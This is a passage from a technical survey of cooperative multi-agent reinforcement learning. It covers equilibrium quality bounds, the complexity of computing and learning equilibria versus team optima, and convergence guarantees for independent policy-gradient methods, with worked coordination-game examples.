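In the coordination game, let $\pi'$ be (a, a). From (a, b), one agent's switch to a reaches (a, a) and the other agent already plays a, so the average return is 1, half the optimum, and $\alpha$ can be at most 1/2. From (b, b), either agent's switch to a yields 0, so $\beta$ must be at least $2\alpha$. The values $\alpha=1/2$ and $\beta=1$ satisfy all the other comparisons. They guarantee that every equilibrium achieves at least a quarter of the optimum, and the worst one achieves a third.

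The bound degrades slowly for approximate equilibria. If every agent gets at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the most it could get by changing its policy, the guarantee is $(1-\varepsilon)\alpha/(1+(1-\varepsilon)\beta)$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this lowers the coordination game's bound from 25% to about 24%. Smoothness gives no useful bound for the ten-agent game of the previous section, because that game has an equilibrium worth 0.

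Comparing pairs of joint actions is enough in a one-shot game, but a Markov game has far too many policies to compare, so Chen, Zhang and Doan offer a sufficient condition that treats rewards and transitions separately. The condition is very demanding. The coordination game fails the reward part even though it is smooth, because a switch from (b, b) towards (a, a) must keep some fixed share of the payoff of (a, a) but keeps none of it. The transition part requires the discounted time in each state to stay within a constant factor when one of two agents changes its policy. The crate game fails this part because the crate never leaves the start if one agent pushes forward and the other back.

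Chen, Zhang and Doan apply these ideas to Markov potential games, where a single function measures every agent's gain from changing its own policy. Team Markov games are a special case. In softmax policy gradient, each agent keeps a number for every state and action, chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers, and adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises its value. If the numbers converge, the resulting policy is an equilibrium. If each agent's objective also includes a penalty for probabilities close to zero, the agents reach a policy with a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Both results assume that the gradients are exact and that play visits every state.

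Their price-of-anarchy result for learning covers only a variant in which one agent at a time moves close to its best reply, and each round keeps only the most valuable change. If a team's current policy is worth less than $\alpha/((1+\beta)(1+\sigma))$ of the optimum, for some $\sigma>0$, then by smoothness the best single-agent change multiplies the value by more than $1+\sigma(1+\beta)$. This can happen only a limited number of times. With exact best replies, $\alpha=1/2$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, each such change raises the value by more than 20%, so a team that starts at a hundredth of the optimum can pass through at most 25 policies worth less than 23% of it.

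In simulated coordination games with two, three and five agents, natural policy gradient with all agents updating at once achieved the highest ratios, but this result does not cover that method. Less is known theoretically about Markov games in which agents' rewards differ arbitrarily. Some learning rules converge to correlated equilibria in these games, but Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, describe the price of anarchy of these equilibria as unknown.

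### Diminishing returns

Smoothness gives a useful bound when a single agent can realise a fair share of the optimum without the others' cooperation. This is plausible when agents' contributions overlap, as when several drones photograph the same objects. A team reward is submodular if an agent's contribution never grows as others join, and monotone if an extra agent never hurts. Formally, let $f(A)$ be the payoff from a set $A$ of individual actions, with $f(\emptyset)=0$. For any sets $A\subseteq B$ and any action $x$ outside $B$,

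$$f(A\cup\{x\})-f(A)\;\ge\; f(B\cup\{x\})-f(B)\;\ge\;0.$$

In a one-shot game with such a payoff, every equilibrium is worth at least half the optimum. Let $a$ be a deterministic equilibrium, $a^*$ an optimal joint action, and $a_{-i}$ the actions of everyone but agent $i$. Then

$$\begin{aligned} f(a^*)\le f(a\cup a^*) &\le f(a)+\sum_i\big[f(a_{-i}\cup\{a_i^*\})-f(a_{-i})\big]\\ &\le f(a)+\sum_i\big[f(a)-f(a_{-i})\big]\le 2f(a).\end{aligned}$$

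The first inequality holds because adding actions never lowers the value. The second holds because adding the optimal actions one by one gains no more in total than adding each of them to a smaller set. The third holds because no agent can gain by switching to $a_i^*$. The last holds because the agents' contributions, each measured with all the others present, add up to at most the total value. Taking averages extends the same reasoning to equilibria in which agents randomise.

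The factor of one half is the best possible. Suppose sites X and Y each contain one object. Drone 1 can watch either site, while drone 2 can watch X or an empty field. If drone 1 watches X and drone 2 watches the field, the team sees one object, and neither drone can increase that number by switching alone. If drone 1 watches Y and drone 2 watches X, the team sees both objects.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) extends such rewards to sequential problems. Each agent moves through its own states, unaffected by the others, and the team's reward at every step is monotone and submodular in the agents' states and actions. The paper's greedy algorithm plans for one agent at a time, maximising what that agent adds to the agents already planned. When the dynamics are known, the resulting policy achieves at least half the value of the best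 joint policy, up to a sampling error, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of agents. The policy need not be an equilibrium. In the example above, the algorithm finds the optimum if it plans for drone 2 first, but if it plans for drone 1 first, it may send drone 1 to X and leave drone 2 with nothing to add.

Overlap can also occur over time, since a second look at a road is worth little if a drone has just inspected it. Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, allow the reward to depend on the agents' entire trajectories. They define $c_m$ as the largest fraction by which visits more than $m$ steps old can reduce the value of a current visit. Their greedy algorithm gives each agent a memory of its own last $m$ states, and with high probability it achieves a fraction

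$$\frac{1-c_m}{2-c_m}$$

of the optimum, again up to sampling error. The optimum here allows every agent to use the full history of the whole team. The guarantee assumes that the agents' dynamics are known and independent, and that the algorithm can evaluate the reward of any set of visits exactly.

In their traffic-monitoring example, a road's value drops to zero when a drone inspects it and recovers to a fraction $1-e^{-\beta\ell}$ of its full value after $\ell$ steps, where $\beta$ is now the recovery rate. This gives $c_m=e^{-\beta(m+1)}$ for any memory shorter than the whole task. At $\beta=0.4$, the guaranteed fraction is 25% without memory and 44% with a memory of three steps, but computation time grows exponentially with $m$. If roads never recover, $c_m=1$ and the guaranteed fraction is zero.

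Zolfimoselo and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation on a 20-by-20 road grid over 20 steps. With 20 drones and roads that recovered gradually, memory helped the algorithm earn higher returns than the greedy method of Chen, Qian and colleagues. Given the same computation time as a policy-gradient method, it performed about as well with up to six drones and better with ten or more. With 20 times as much computation time, the policy-gradient method earned up to 6% more than the algorithm for teams of up to 15 drones, but still earned less with 30.

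Designers can often tell in advance, from the form of the reward, that it has diminishing returns. The number of distinct objects in view is always submodular, and Chen, Qian and colleagues cite information gain in map exploration as another example. The crate game has the opposite structure, because one agent pushing forward achieves nothing until the other does too.

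## How much harder is it to find the optimum than an equilibrium?

Finding a good policy takes only computing time if the team already knows the rewards and transition probabilities. If the team has to learn them by acting, it also needs samples, where one sample is one play of a joint action and the payoff that follows.

### Computing with the full table

Suppose the team has a table of $r(s,a)$ and $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for every state and joint action, and let $N=|A_1|\cdots|A_n|$ be the number of joint actions. One round of the Bellman update goes through every state, joint action and next state, which takes about $|S|^2N$ steps. Linear programming finds $V^*$ exactly. In a one-state game, the team only needs to find the largest reward in the table. These methods all run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size.

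Agents with separate rewards can have trouble finding an equilibrium even with the whole table. D'Andrea and Light cite a proof that, under a standard assumption, approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is intractable with only two players who take turns. In a team, the optimal policy is such an equilibrium, so the table is enough to find one.

But the input here is the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. With twenty agents and five actions each, it has about 95 trillion entries per state. In practice, a large team's payoff comes from a shorter description, such as a formula or a list of interactions, and the running time should be polynomial in the length of that description.

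### Computing from a short description

Suppose 100 agents are the nodes of a graph and each chooses a or b. Every edge has a weight, which the team earns if the two agents it connects choose differently. At most 4,950 weights describe the game, but there are $2^{100}$ joint actions. The best joint action splits the nodes into two groups with the greatest possible weight between them. Finding it is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for Max-Cut would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Some graphs are easier, including sparse ones on which an algorithm can optimise the agents' choices in sequence.

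Finding an equilibrium of this game requires no computation. If every agent tosses a fair coin, each edge gives its reward half the time whatever any one agent does, so no agent can gain by changing policy alone. The team's expected reward is half the total weight, which is at least half the optimum.

For some other games with short descriptions, even roughly approximating the optimum is NP-hard. Suppose each agent sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and the team earns 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether the optimum is 1 or 0 is the satisfiability problem, which is also NP-hard, and an algorithm that always came within 0.99 of the optimum would solve it. But 100 agents can find an equilibrium by evaluating the formula at most 101 times. They start from any joint action and test what happens when each agent alone switches its choice. If the formula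 is true in any of these cases, they have found an optimum. Otherwise, the joint action they started from is an equilibrium.

### When an equilibrium is hard to compute too

An optimal joint action is an equilibrium, so finding an equilibrium is never harder than finding the optimum, but it can still be hard. The obvious method is to let agents improve the payoff one at a time until no agent can improve it alone. This must end, because the payoff rises at every step and there are finitely many joint actions, but it may take exponentially many steps.

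The class PLS (polynomial local search) contains problems that ask for a local optimum among discrete options. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) studies network coordination games, in which linked pairs of agents share payoffs and each agent receives the total from its own pairs. Giving every agent the total over all pairs would not change the equilibria, since an agent's action affects only the payoffs of its own pairs. Cai and Daskalakis proved in 2011 that finding a deterministic equilibrium of these games is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PLS.

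Agents who randomise have more equilibria to choose from, and coin-tossing solved the Max-Cut game immediately. To see whether randomising helps in general, we treat the team's expected payoff as a smooth function of the agents' action probabilities. In the two-action coordination game, this payoff is $3pq-p-q+1$, with slope $3q-1$ in $p$ and $3p-1$ in $q$. Gradient ascent changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. It stops at $(1,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1/3,1/3)$, which are the game's three equilibria. In every one-shot team game, the equilibria are exactly the points where gradient ascent stops.

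Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced the class CLS (continuous local search) in 2011 for problems of this kind. Fearnley and colleagues later proved that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD contains problems that reduce to finding a fixed point of a continuous function. Finding a Nash equilibrium when players have separate payoffs is among the hardest problems in PPAD. A polynomial-time algorithm for one CLS-complete problem would make every problem in CLS solvable in polynomial time.

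Finding an equilibrium is a search problem that always has a solution, and its solutions are easy to check. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) explain in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that such a problem cannot be NP-hard unless NP and co-NP coincide, which few researchers expect. The evidence that CLS-complete problems are intractable therefore comes from cryptographic assumptions and from the failure to find fast algorithms.

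Babichenko and Rubinstein (2020) proved in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* that finding an equilibrium is CLS-complete for teams with many agents, even if the payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only five agents. Their proof turns the problem of finding where gradient ascent stops into a team game in which agents represent the binary digits of a number. The number should increase slightly whenever this raises the payoff, but going from 0111 to 1000 requires four agents to switch at once. The digit agents alone could therefore get stuck at an equilibrium that doesn't correspond to any solution of the original problem. To prevent this, the proof adds an agent that can override the trailing digits by itself.

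Anagnostides and colleagues have since shown that the problem remains CLS-complete when agents interact only in pairs and have two actions each. So the coin-tossing shortcut depends on the special payoffs of Max-Cut.

All these hardness results for randomised equilibria hold only when the allowed error shrinks exponentially as the description of the game grows. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a Nash gap of 0.01 is acceptable, gradient ascent reaches an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. The satisfiability game shows that the same tolerance doesn't make the optimum easier to find.

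Teams with only a few agents can find an equilibrium by picking the largest entry in the payoff table, unless a requirement such as symmetry excludes it. Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and the team earns 1 if they choose differently and 0 otherwise. Requiring both agents to follow the same policy rules out both optimal joint actions. The only equilibrium left is for each agent to toss a fair coin, which earns the team 1/2 on average. Ghosh and Hollender proved that finding a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete for two agents with a common payoff, even when the full payoff table is given. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that the problem remains in CLS for teams of any size and for other symmetries, such as interchangeable actions.

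The shortcut also fails when the team faces an opponent, because the team no longer controls the whole joint action. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding an equilibrium between two teammates and one opponent is CLS-complete. With two opponents, the problem is as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, according to *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026). In the following table, a moderate error is one that shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

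| Problem | Exponentially small error | Moderate error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium of a large team with pairwise payoffs | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Symmetric equilibrium of a two-agent team | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Equilibrium of two teammates against one opponent | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| Equilibrium of two teams of two | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |
| Optimum of a team whose payoff is a logical formula | NP-hard | NP-hard |

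### One rewarded joint action among millions

Unlimited computing power would remove all these obstacles, but a team still wouldn't know payoffs it has never observed. Consider a one-state game with $N$ joint actions, one of which has payoff 1 while the rest have payoff 0. The learner doesn't know which one has payoff 1. It tries $m$ joint actions, choosing each based on the results so far, and then commits to a policy.

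Suppose the rewarded joint action is equally likely to be any of the $N$. As long as every payoff is 0, the learner has no clue to where the reward is, so the probability that its $m$ tries include the rewarded joint action is at most $m/N$. If they don't, the learner commits to a policy that cannot depend on where the reward is. Averaged over all possible locations, this policy plays the rewarded joint action with probability at most $1/N$. Therefore

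$$\mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of the final policy}]\;\le\;\frac{m+1}{N}.$$

A randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones, so the same bound applies to it. For at least one location of the reward, the learner does no better than its average over all locations. It therefore needs at least $N/2-1$ tries to guarantee an expected optimality gap of at most 1/2. For ten agents with five actions each, that is 4,882,812 tries, although the agents have only 50 individual actions in total. An eleventh agent with five actions would multiply the number of tries by about five.

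In the same game, almost every joint action is an equilibrium. A joint action fails to be one only if changing one agent's action would earn the reward, which is true of 40 of the 9,765,625 joint actions. The team can confirm that it has an equilibrium with 41 tries, one for the joint action itself and one for each alternative action of each agent, but that equilibrium will almost certainly be worth 0.

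Those 41 tries would be enough to find the optimum if the payoff were a sum of one-agent terms. Each of the 40 alternatives shows how much one agent gains by switching, and that gain is the same whatever the others do, so each agent can then pick its best action separately. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2023) gives algorithms that use a similar structure to plan over many steps with a simulator. When the Q-function is built from separate features of each agent, the algorithms' computing time and number of simulator queries grow polynomially with the number of agents.

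Noise makes the search longer. If one of the $N$ joint actions has an average reward $\varepsilon$ higher than the others, distinguishing it from any one of them takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ plays, and finding it takes on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$. A single-agent learning algorithm that treats each joint action as one action matches this dependence on $N$ and $\varepsilon$. Exponentially many plays are therefore unavoidable in the worst case, and a team can do with fewer only if the game has structure to exploit.

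### Learning an equilibrium from samples

Finding an equilibrium of a team Markov game takes far fewer samples than finding the optimum. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2021) proved this for all Markov potential games with an algorithm called Nash-CA (Nash coordinate ascent). The setting has episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

In each round of Nash-CA, the agents take turns learning a near-best reply while the others keep their policies fixed, so each learner faces an ordinary one-agent problem. This takes agent $i$ about $H^3|S||A_i|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The algorithm then estimates how much each agent's new policy would gain. If the largest estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the algorithm adopts that policy; otherwise it stops.

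Even after allowing for estimation errors, every adopted policy raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon/4$. In a team, the potential is simply the team's value, which is at most $H$, so there can be no more than about $4H/\varepsilon$ rounds. Adding up the cost of all the agents in all the rounds gives a total on the order of

$$\frac{H^4\,|S|\,\sum_i|A_i|}{\varepsilon^3}$$

episodes for small $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The agents' action counts appear as a sum because the algorithm never tries out two agents' changes together. For the same reason, it would stop at an equilibrium worth 0 in almost every run of the hidden-reward game.

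In games without a potential function, finding even an approximate equilibrium can require exponentially many samples. Song and colleagues cite such a lower bound for one-shot games with two actions per player and no noise. They also show that coarse correlated equilibria, a weaker target, can be learned sample-efficiently in every Markov game.

| Learning target | Factor due to actions | Ten agents, five actions each |
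| --- | --- | --- |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, any Markov game | Largest action count | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium, team or other Markov potential game | Sum of action counts | 50 |
| Team-optimal policy | Product of action counts | 9,765,625 |

Policy-gradient methods also avoid the product of action counts, but *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) gives sample requirements for two of them that scale as $1/\varepsilon^6$ and $1/\varepsilon^5$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the $1/\varepsilon^6$ factor is a million, while Nash-CA's $1/\varepsilon^3$ factor is a thousand. Song and colleagues also proved that learning a deterministic equilibrium takes at least on the order of $H^2\sum_i|A_i|/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, even in a team, which left a gap of at least a factor of $1/\varepsilon$ between this lower bound and Nash-CA's upper bound.

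Later work has mostly covered more kinds of games and learners. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) uses linear approximations of each agent's values to extend Nash-CA to games with too many states to list, and keeps the $1/\varepsilon^3$ rate. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) bounds the average Nash gap over time for agents that learn independently and observe only their own costs. None of these results concerns the optimality gap.

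The number of states can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each of ten robots can be in five places, $|S|$ is 9,765,625, and the bound for Nash-CA is proportional to $|S|$. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) avoids this growth when the agents' states evolve separately. Its sample bound for an approximate equilibrium depends on each agent's own numbers of states and actions, and grows with the fourth power of the number of agents.

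### Many agents that are alike

If agents are interchangeable, the team needs to know only how many are in each state, not which ones. A thousand agents with two states each have $2^{1000}$ joint states but only 1,001 possible counts. A random sample of 25 agents has 26 possible counts, and it estimates the fraction in either state with a standard error of at most about 0.1.

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, apply this idea to one global agent, such as a central coordinator, and $n$ identical local agents, such as robots. The team's reward is

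$$r(s,a)=r_g(s_g,a_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i),$$

where $g$ denotes the global agent. A local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. At each step the global agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen local agents, while each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's.

The algorithm alternates between learning a policy for the global agent, in a smaller system with $k$ local agents, and improving the policy that all the local agents share. It holds one policy fixed while it updates the other, starting with the global agent's. It keeps a new policy only if the estimated value rises by more than a set tolerance, and stops when a proposed change makes too little difference. With high probability, the result is an approximate equilibrium with a Nash gap on the order of $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors. The sample bound depends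 on $k$ but not on $n$.

The constants in this guarantee are large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, no policy can have a Nash gap above 10, and the proved bound on the gap falls below 10 only when $k$ exceeds 40,000. If local agents have two states each, the sample bound grows as $k^{8.5}$. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how its bounds scale with $k$ than for choosing $k$ in a real system.

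The equilibrium can also be suboptimal, even though the local agents change policy together. Suppose each agent's action sets that agent's next state to A or B, and every local agent earns the following reward at each step.

| | Local agent in A | Local agent in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global agent in A | 4 | 0 |
| Global agent in B | 2 | 3 |

The algorithm starts from uniformly random policies. On average, half the local agents are in each state, so the global agent expects 2 from A and 2.5 from B, and chooses B. The local agents then do best by choosing B too. Neither side can gain by changing alone, and the team earns 3 per step instead of 4.

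Anand and Karmarkar aim for an equilibrium because their agents observe too little of the joint state to carry out a policy that depends on all of it. An earlier algorithm, from *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024), gets close to the optimum for the same kind of reward. Each local agent can also sample the states of $k-1$ others, and training chooses the actions of the global agent and $k$ local agents together. The resulting policy is within about $1/\sqrt k$ of the team-optimal value, again up to constants and logarithmic factors. In the example above, joint training would compare everyone playing A with everyone playing B, and choose A.

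The hidden-reward lower bound doesn't apply to this model, because the reward is an average over interchangeable agents and cannot depend on one exact combination of their actions. The Q-table can be made much smaller, by an amount that depends on how many states and actions each agent has. With two of each, and ignoring the global agent's states and actions, the full Q-table for 1,000 local agents has about $10^{602}$ entries. Recording only how many agents are in each state and take each action reduces this to about $4\times10^{12}$, and sampling 25 of the agents reduces it to about 1.6 million.

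## What do methods that improve each agent's policy separately guarantee?

An agent can improve its own policy without searching through joint actions by treating the other agents as part of the environment and finding which of its own actions works best given their policies. Many learning methods for teams work this way, with agents updating their policies either simultaneously or in turn. Their convergence proofs bound the Nash gap but not the optimality gap. Entropy regularisation is a partial exception because it changes the objective until only one solution remains.

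### The gradient each agent follows

Suppose agent $i$ switches from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ while the others keep their policies, and call the new joint policy $\pi'$. If we add up the values $V^\pi$ along a path that $\pi'$ generates, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did in the proof that no policy beats $V^*$:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

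The other agents still randomise as before, so agent $i$'s action matters only through an average over theirs:

$$\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the team spends in state $s$ under $\pi$. The gain from the switch is then

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0)-V^{\pi}(s_0)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_{a_i}\big[\pi_i'(a_i\mid s)-\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\big]\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

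This formula is exact for a change of any size. A small change in policy barely alters $d$, so the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial V^\pi(s_0)}{\partial \pi_i(a_i\mid s)}=\frac{d^\pi(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i^\pi(s,a_i).$$

An agent can estimate $\bar Q_i^\pi$ from its own actions and the team's reward, without observing the other agents' actions. But $\bar Q_i^\pi$ averages over the others' current policies, so an action that is part of a good joint action can have a low value if the others rarely play their parts. In the climbing game, action a has a negative average against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, so gradient ascent from uniform policies lowers the probability of a and ends at the suboptimal equilibrium (b, b).

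Averaging does no harm in the crate game. If each agent pushes forward with any positive probability in both cells, pushing forward has a higher averaged value than pushing back. Gradient ascent from any such policy therefore ends with both agents always pushing forward, which is optimal. Both agents always pushing back is also an equilibrium, but gradient ascent leaves it once the policies are even slightly randomised.

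### Two basins in the coordination game

In the two-action coordination game, let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities with which the agents play a. The expected payoff and its gradient are

$$J(p,q)=1-p-q+3pq,\qquad \nabla J=(3q-1,\;3p-1).$$

The mixed equilibrium (1/3, 1/3) is a saddle. The payoff rises if both probabilities move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions. If the agents follow the gradient in continuous time, the sum and the difference of their probabilities evolve separately:

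$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(p+q-\tfrac23\Big)=3\Big(p+q-\tfrac23\Big),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(p-q)=-3(p-q).$$

The agents' probabilities approach each other, while their sum moves away from 2/3. Projection keeps each probability between 0 and 1 and does not change which side of 2/3 the sum is on. A team that starts with $p+q<2/3$ therefore ends at (b, b), worth 1, and a team that starts with $p+q>2/3$ ends at (a, a), worth 2. The starting points with $p+q<2/3$ form a triangle with area $\tfrac12(2/3)^2=2/9$, so about 22% of uniformly drawn starting points lead to the worse equilibrium.

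Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, use the same game to show that gradient methods can fail even when a team shares its reward and sees the full state. They point to the square where $p$ and $q$ are both below 1/3 and both slopes are negative. The triangle has twice the area of that square because it also includes starting points where one agent plays a with probability above 1/3 and the team still ends at (b, b).

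Penalizing mismatches enlarges the triangle of starting points that lead to (b, b). If a mismatch earns the team $-P$ instead of 0, a is the better choice for an agent only when its partner plays a with probability above $t=(1+P)/(3+2P)$. The triangle then contains a fraction $2t^2$ of starting points, which is 49.5% at $P=100$.

The problem comes from restricting the agents to product policies. A central controller that chooses probabilities $x$ for the joint actions has the linear payoff $J(x)=2x_{aa}+x_{bb}$. From (b, b), it can move a small probability $\delta$ directly to (a, a) and gain $\delta$. If two independent agents each play a with probability $\delta$, they reach (a, a) with probability only $\delta^2$ and mismatch with probability $2\delta(1-\delta)$. Their payoff is $1-2\delta+3\delta^2$, which is below 1 for $0<\delta<2/3$.

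With several states, the value is no longer linear in the joint policy, but a controller can still rely on gradients. Zhang, Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that single-agent policy gradient converges to the global optimum when the objective is the average reward per step.

### Convergence to an equilibrium

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that agents who each follow their own gradient reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. With exact gradients and a small enough step size, at least one of the first $T$ policies has a Nash gap of at most $\varepsilon$, where $T$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem covers every Markov potential game, including team Markov games, where the potential is the team's value.

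The proof has three parts. First, the agents' separate updates amount to one step of gradient ascent on the team's value, because each agent's gradient is a block of the full gradient and each agent can project its own probabilities separately. Second, the value is a smooth function of the policies, so every step raises it by an amount at least proportional to the squared length of the step. Since the value is bounded, the steps cannot all be long. Third, if a step is short, no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. The exact formula for an agent's gain differs from the gradient only in using $d^{\pi'}$ instead of $d^\pi$, and a mismatch coefficient $D$ bounds the effect. $D$ is the largest ratio, over all policies and states, between the share of time spent in a state and the probability of starting there.

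The third step would prove global optimality if there were only one agent. In a team, it compares $\pi$ only with policies that differ in one agent's part, so it can't rule out a gain that requires two agents to change together.

These bounds describe the worst case, and their constants are large. For the crate game with a random starting cell and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula for $T$ gives on the order of 10 billion steps, even though actions matter in only two cells. In an experiment with eight agents choosing among four facilities, Leonardos and colleagues used a step size about 10,000 times larger than the theorem allows, and all ten runs reached an equilibrium. The agents no longer converged consistently when the step size was another ten times larger.

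If the agents estimate gradients from samples, the bound becomes proportional to $1/\varepsilon^6$. Each agent must also take a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon^2$, because the gradient estimates become too noisy when some actions have probabilities close to zero.

*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops the factor $d^\pi(s)$ from the update. Each agent moves its probabilities in state $s$ in the direction of $\bar Q_i^\pi(s,\cdot)$, so it learns as quickly in rarely visited states as in frequently visited ones. The number of steps is still proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, but no longer depends explicitly on the number of states. The paper also gives a version that learns from samples, uses linear approximations of the values, and allows infinitely many states. This version needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$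 samples.

Natural policy gradient takes larger steps where the policy is less sensitive to its parameters. With softmax policies, the update has a simple form:

$$\pi_i^{k+1}(a_i\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i^k(a_i\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar Q_i^{\pi^k}(s,a_i)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, proved that the average Nash gap over $K$ steps falls in proportion to $1/K$. A team therefore needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps, the same order as for a single agent.

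The faster rate requires exact values and several further assumptions. Every policy must visit every state, and the bound contains the factor

$$M=\sup_\pi\max_s \frac{1}{d^\pi(s)}.$$

Shares of time add up to 1, so $M$ is at least the number of states. Each stationary point must also be isolated, meaning that no other stationary point lies arbitrarily close to it. The crate game doesn't meet this condition because actions in the goal cell make no difference, so every policy there is stationary.

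The bound also grows as $1/(c\,\delta)$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that any agent ever gives to its best current actions and $\delta$ is the smallest difference in averaged value between an agent's best and second-best actions. In the coordination game, that difference is $|3q-1|$ for agent 1, which approaches zero near the saddle. Sun and colleagues show that $\delta$ only needs to stay positive in the limit, but the bound then includes an initial period of unspecified length. In their test with three agents and random common rewards, $\delta$ settled at a positive value.

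A method that converges faster can still reach the worse equilibrium from more starting points. If the agents in the coordination game follow the natural gradient in continuous time, the boundary between the two basins is the curve $\sqrt{pq}=1-p-q$. The area below it is about 0.264, so about 26% of uniformly drawn starting points lead to (b, b), compared with 22% under the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient does worse here because it changes probabilities near 0 slowly. An agent that rarely plays a may not start playing it more often before its partner has shifted to b.

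The following table shows how the bounds grow as the permitted Nash gap $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

| Method | Steps with exact values | Sampling bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projected policy gradient | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ |
| Projected steps along averaged Q-values | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Natural policy gradient, under further assumptions | $1/\varepsilon$ | Not covered |

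The optimality gap is as well defined for a team as for one agent, but methods that improve each agent's policy separately do not guarantee that it is small. Sun and colleagues argue instead that the gap does not carry over to several agents, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies.

A policy with a small Nash gap can still be far from optimal, as in the game with one rewarded joint action among 9,765,625. If all ten agents choose uniformly at random, a single agent that switches to its part of the rewarded joint action raises the expected payoff by only about 0.0000004. This starting policy therefore already meets the guarantee for any realistic $\varepsilon$, although its optimality gap is almost 1.

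Exact gradient ascent would still find the reward in this game. For each agent, the averaged value is 1/1,953,125 for the rewarded action and 0 for every other action, so the exact gradient favors the rewarded action. But a theorem that assumes exact gradients doesn't cover how many samples it takes to detect such a small difference.

### Rewards that are almost the same

Agents may have slightly different rewards, for example because each also pays for its own fuel. A Markov α-potential game allows for this: when one agent changes policy, the change in its value may differ from the change in a common potential by up to $\alpha$. If each agent's reward is always within $\xi$ of a common reward, its value is within $\xi/(1-\gamma)$ of the common value, so $\alpha$ is at most $2\xi/(1-\gamma)$. With $\xi=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 0.2.

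*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* extends natural policy gradient to these games. If agents hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the average Nash gap after time $T$ falls as $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate slows to $T^{-2/15}$ if they update at every step from a single observed cost. At these rates, halving the gap requires running for 16 times as long in the first case and about 180 times as long in the second.

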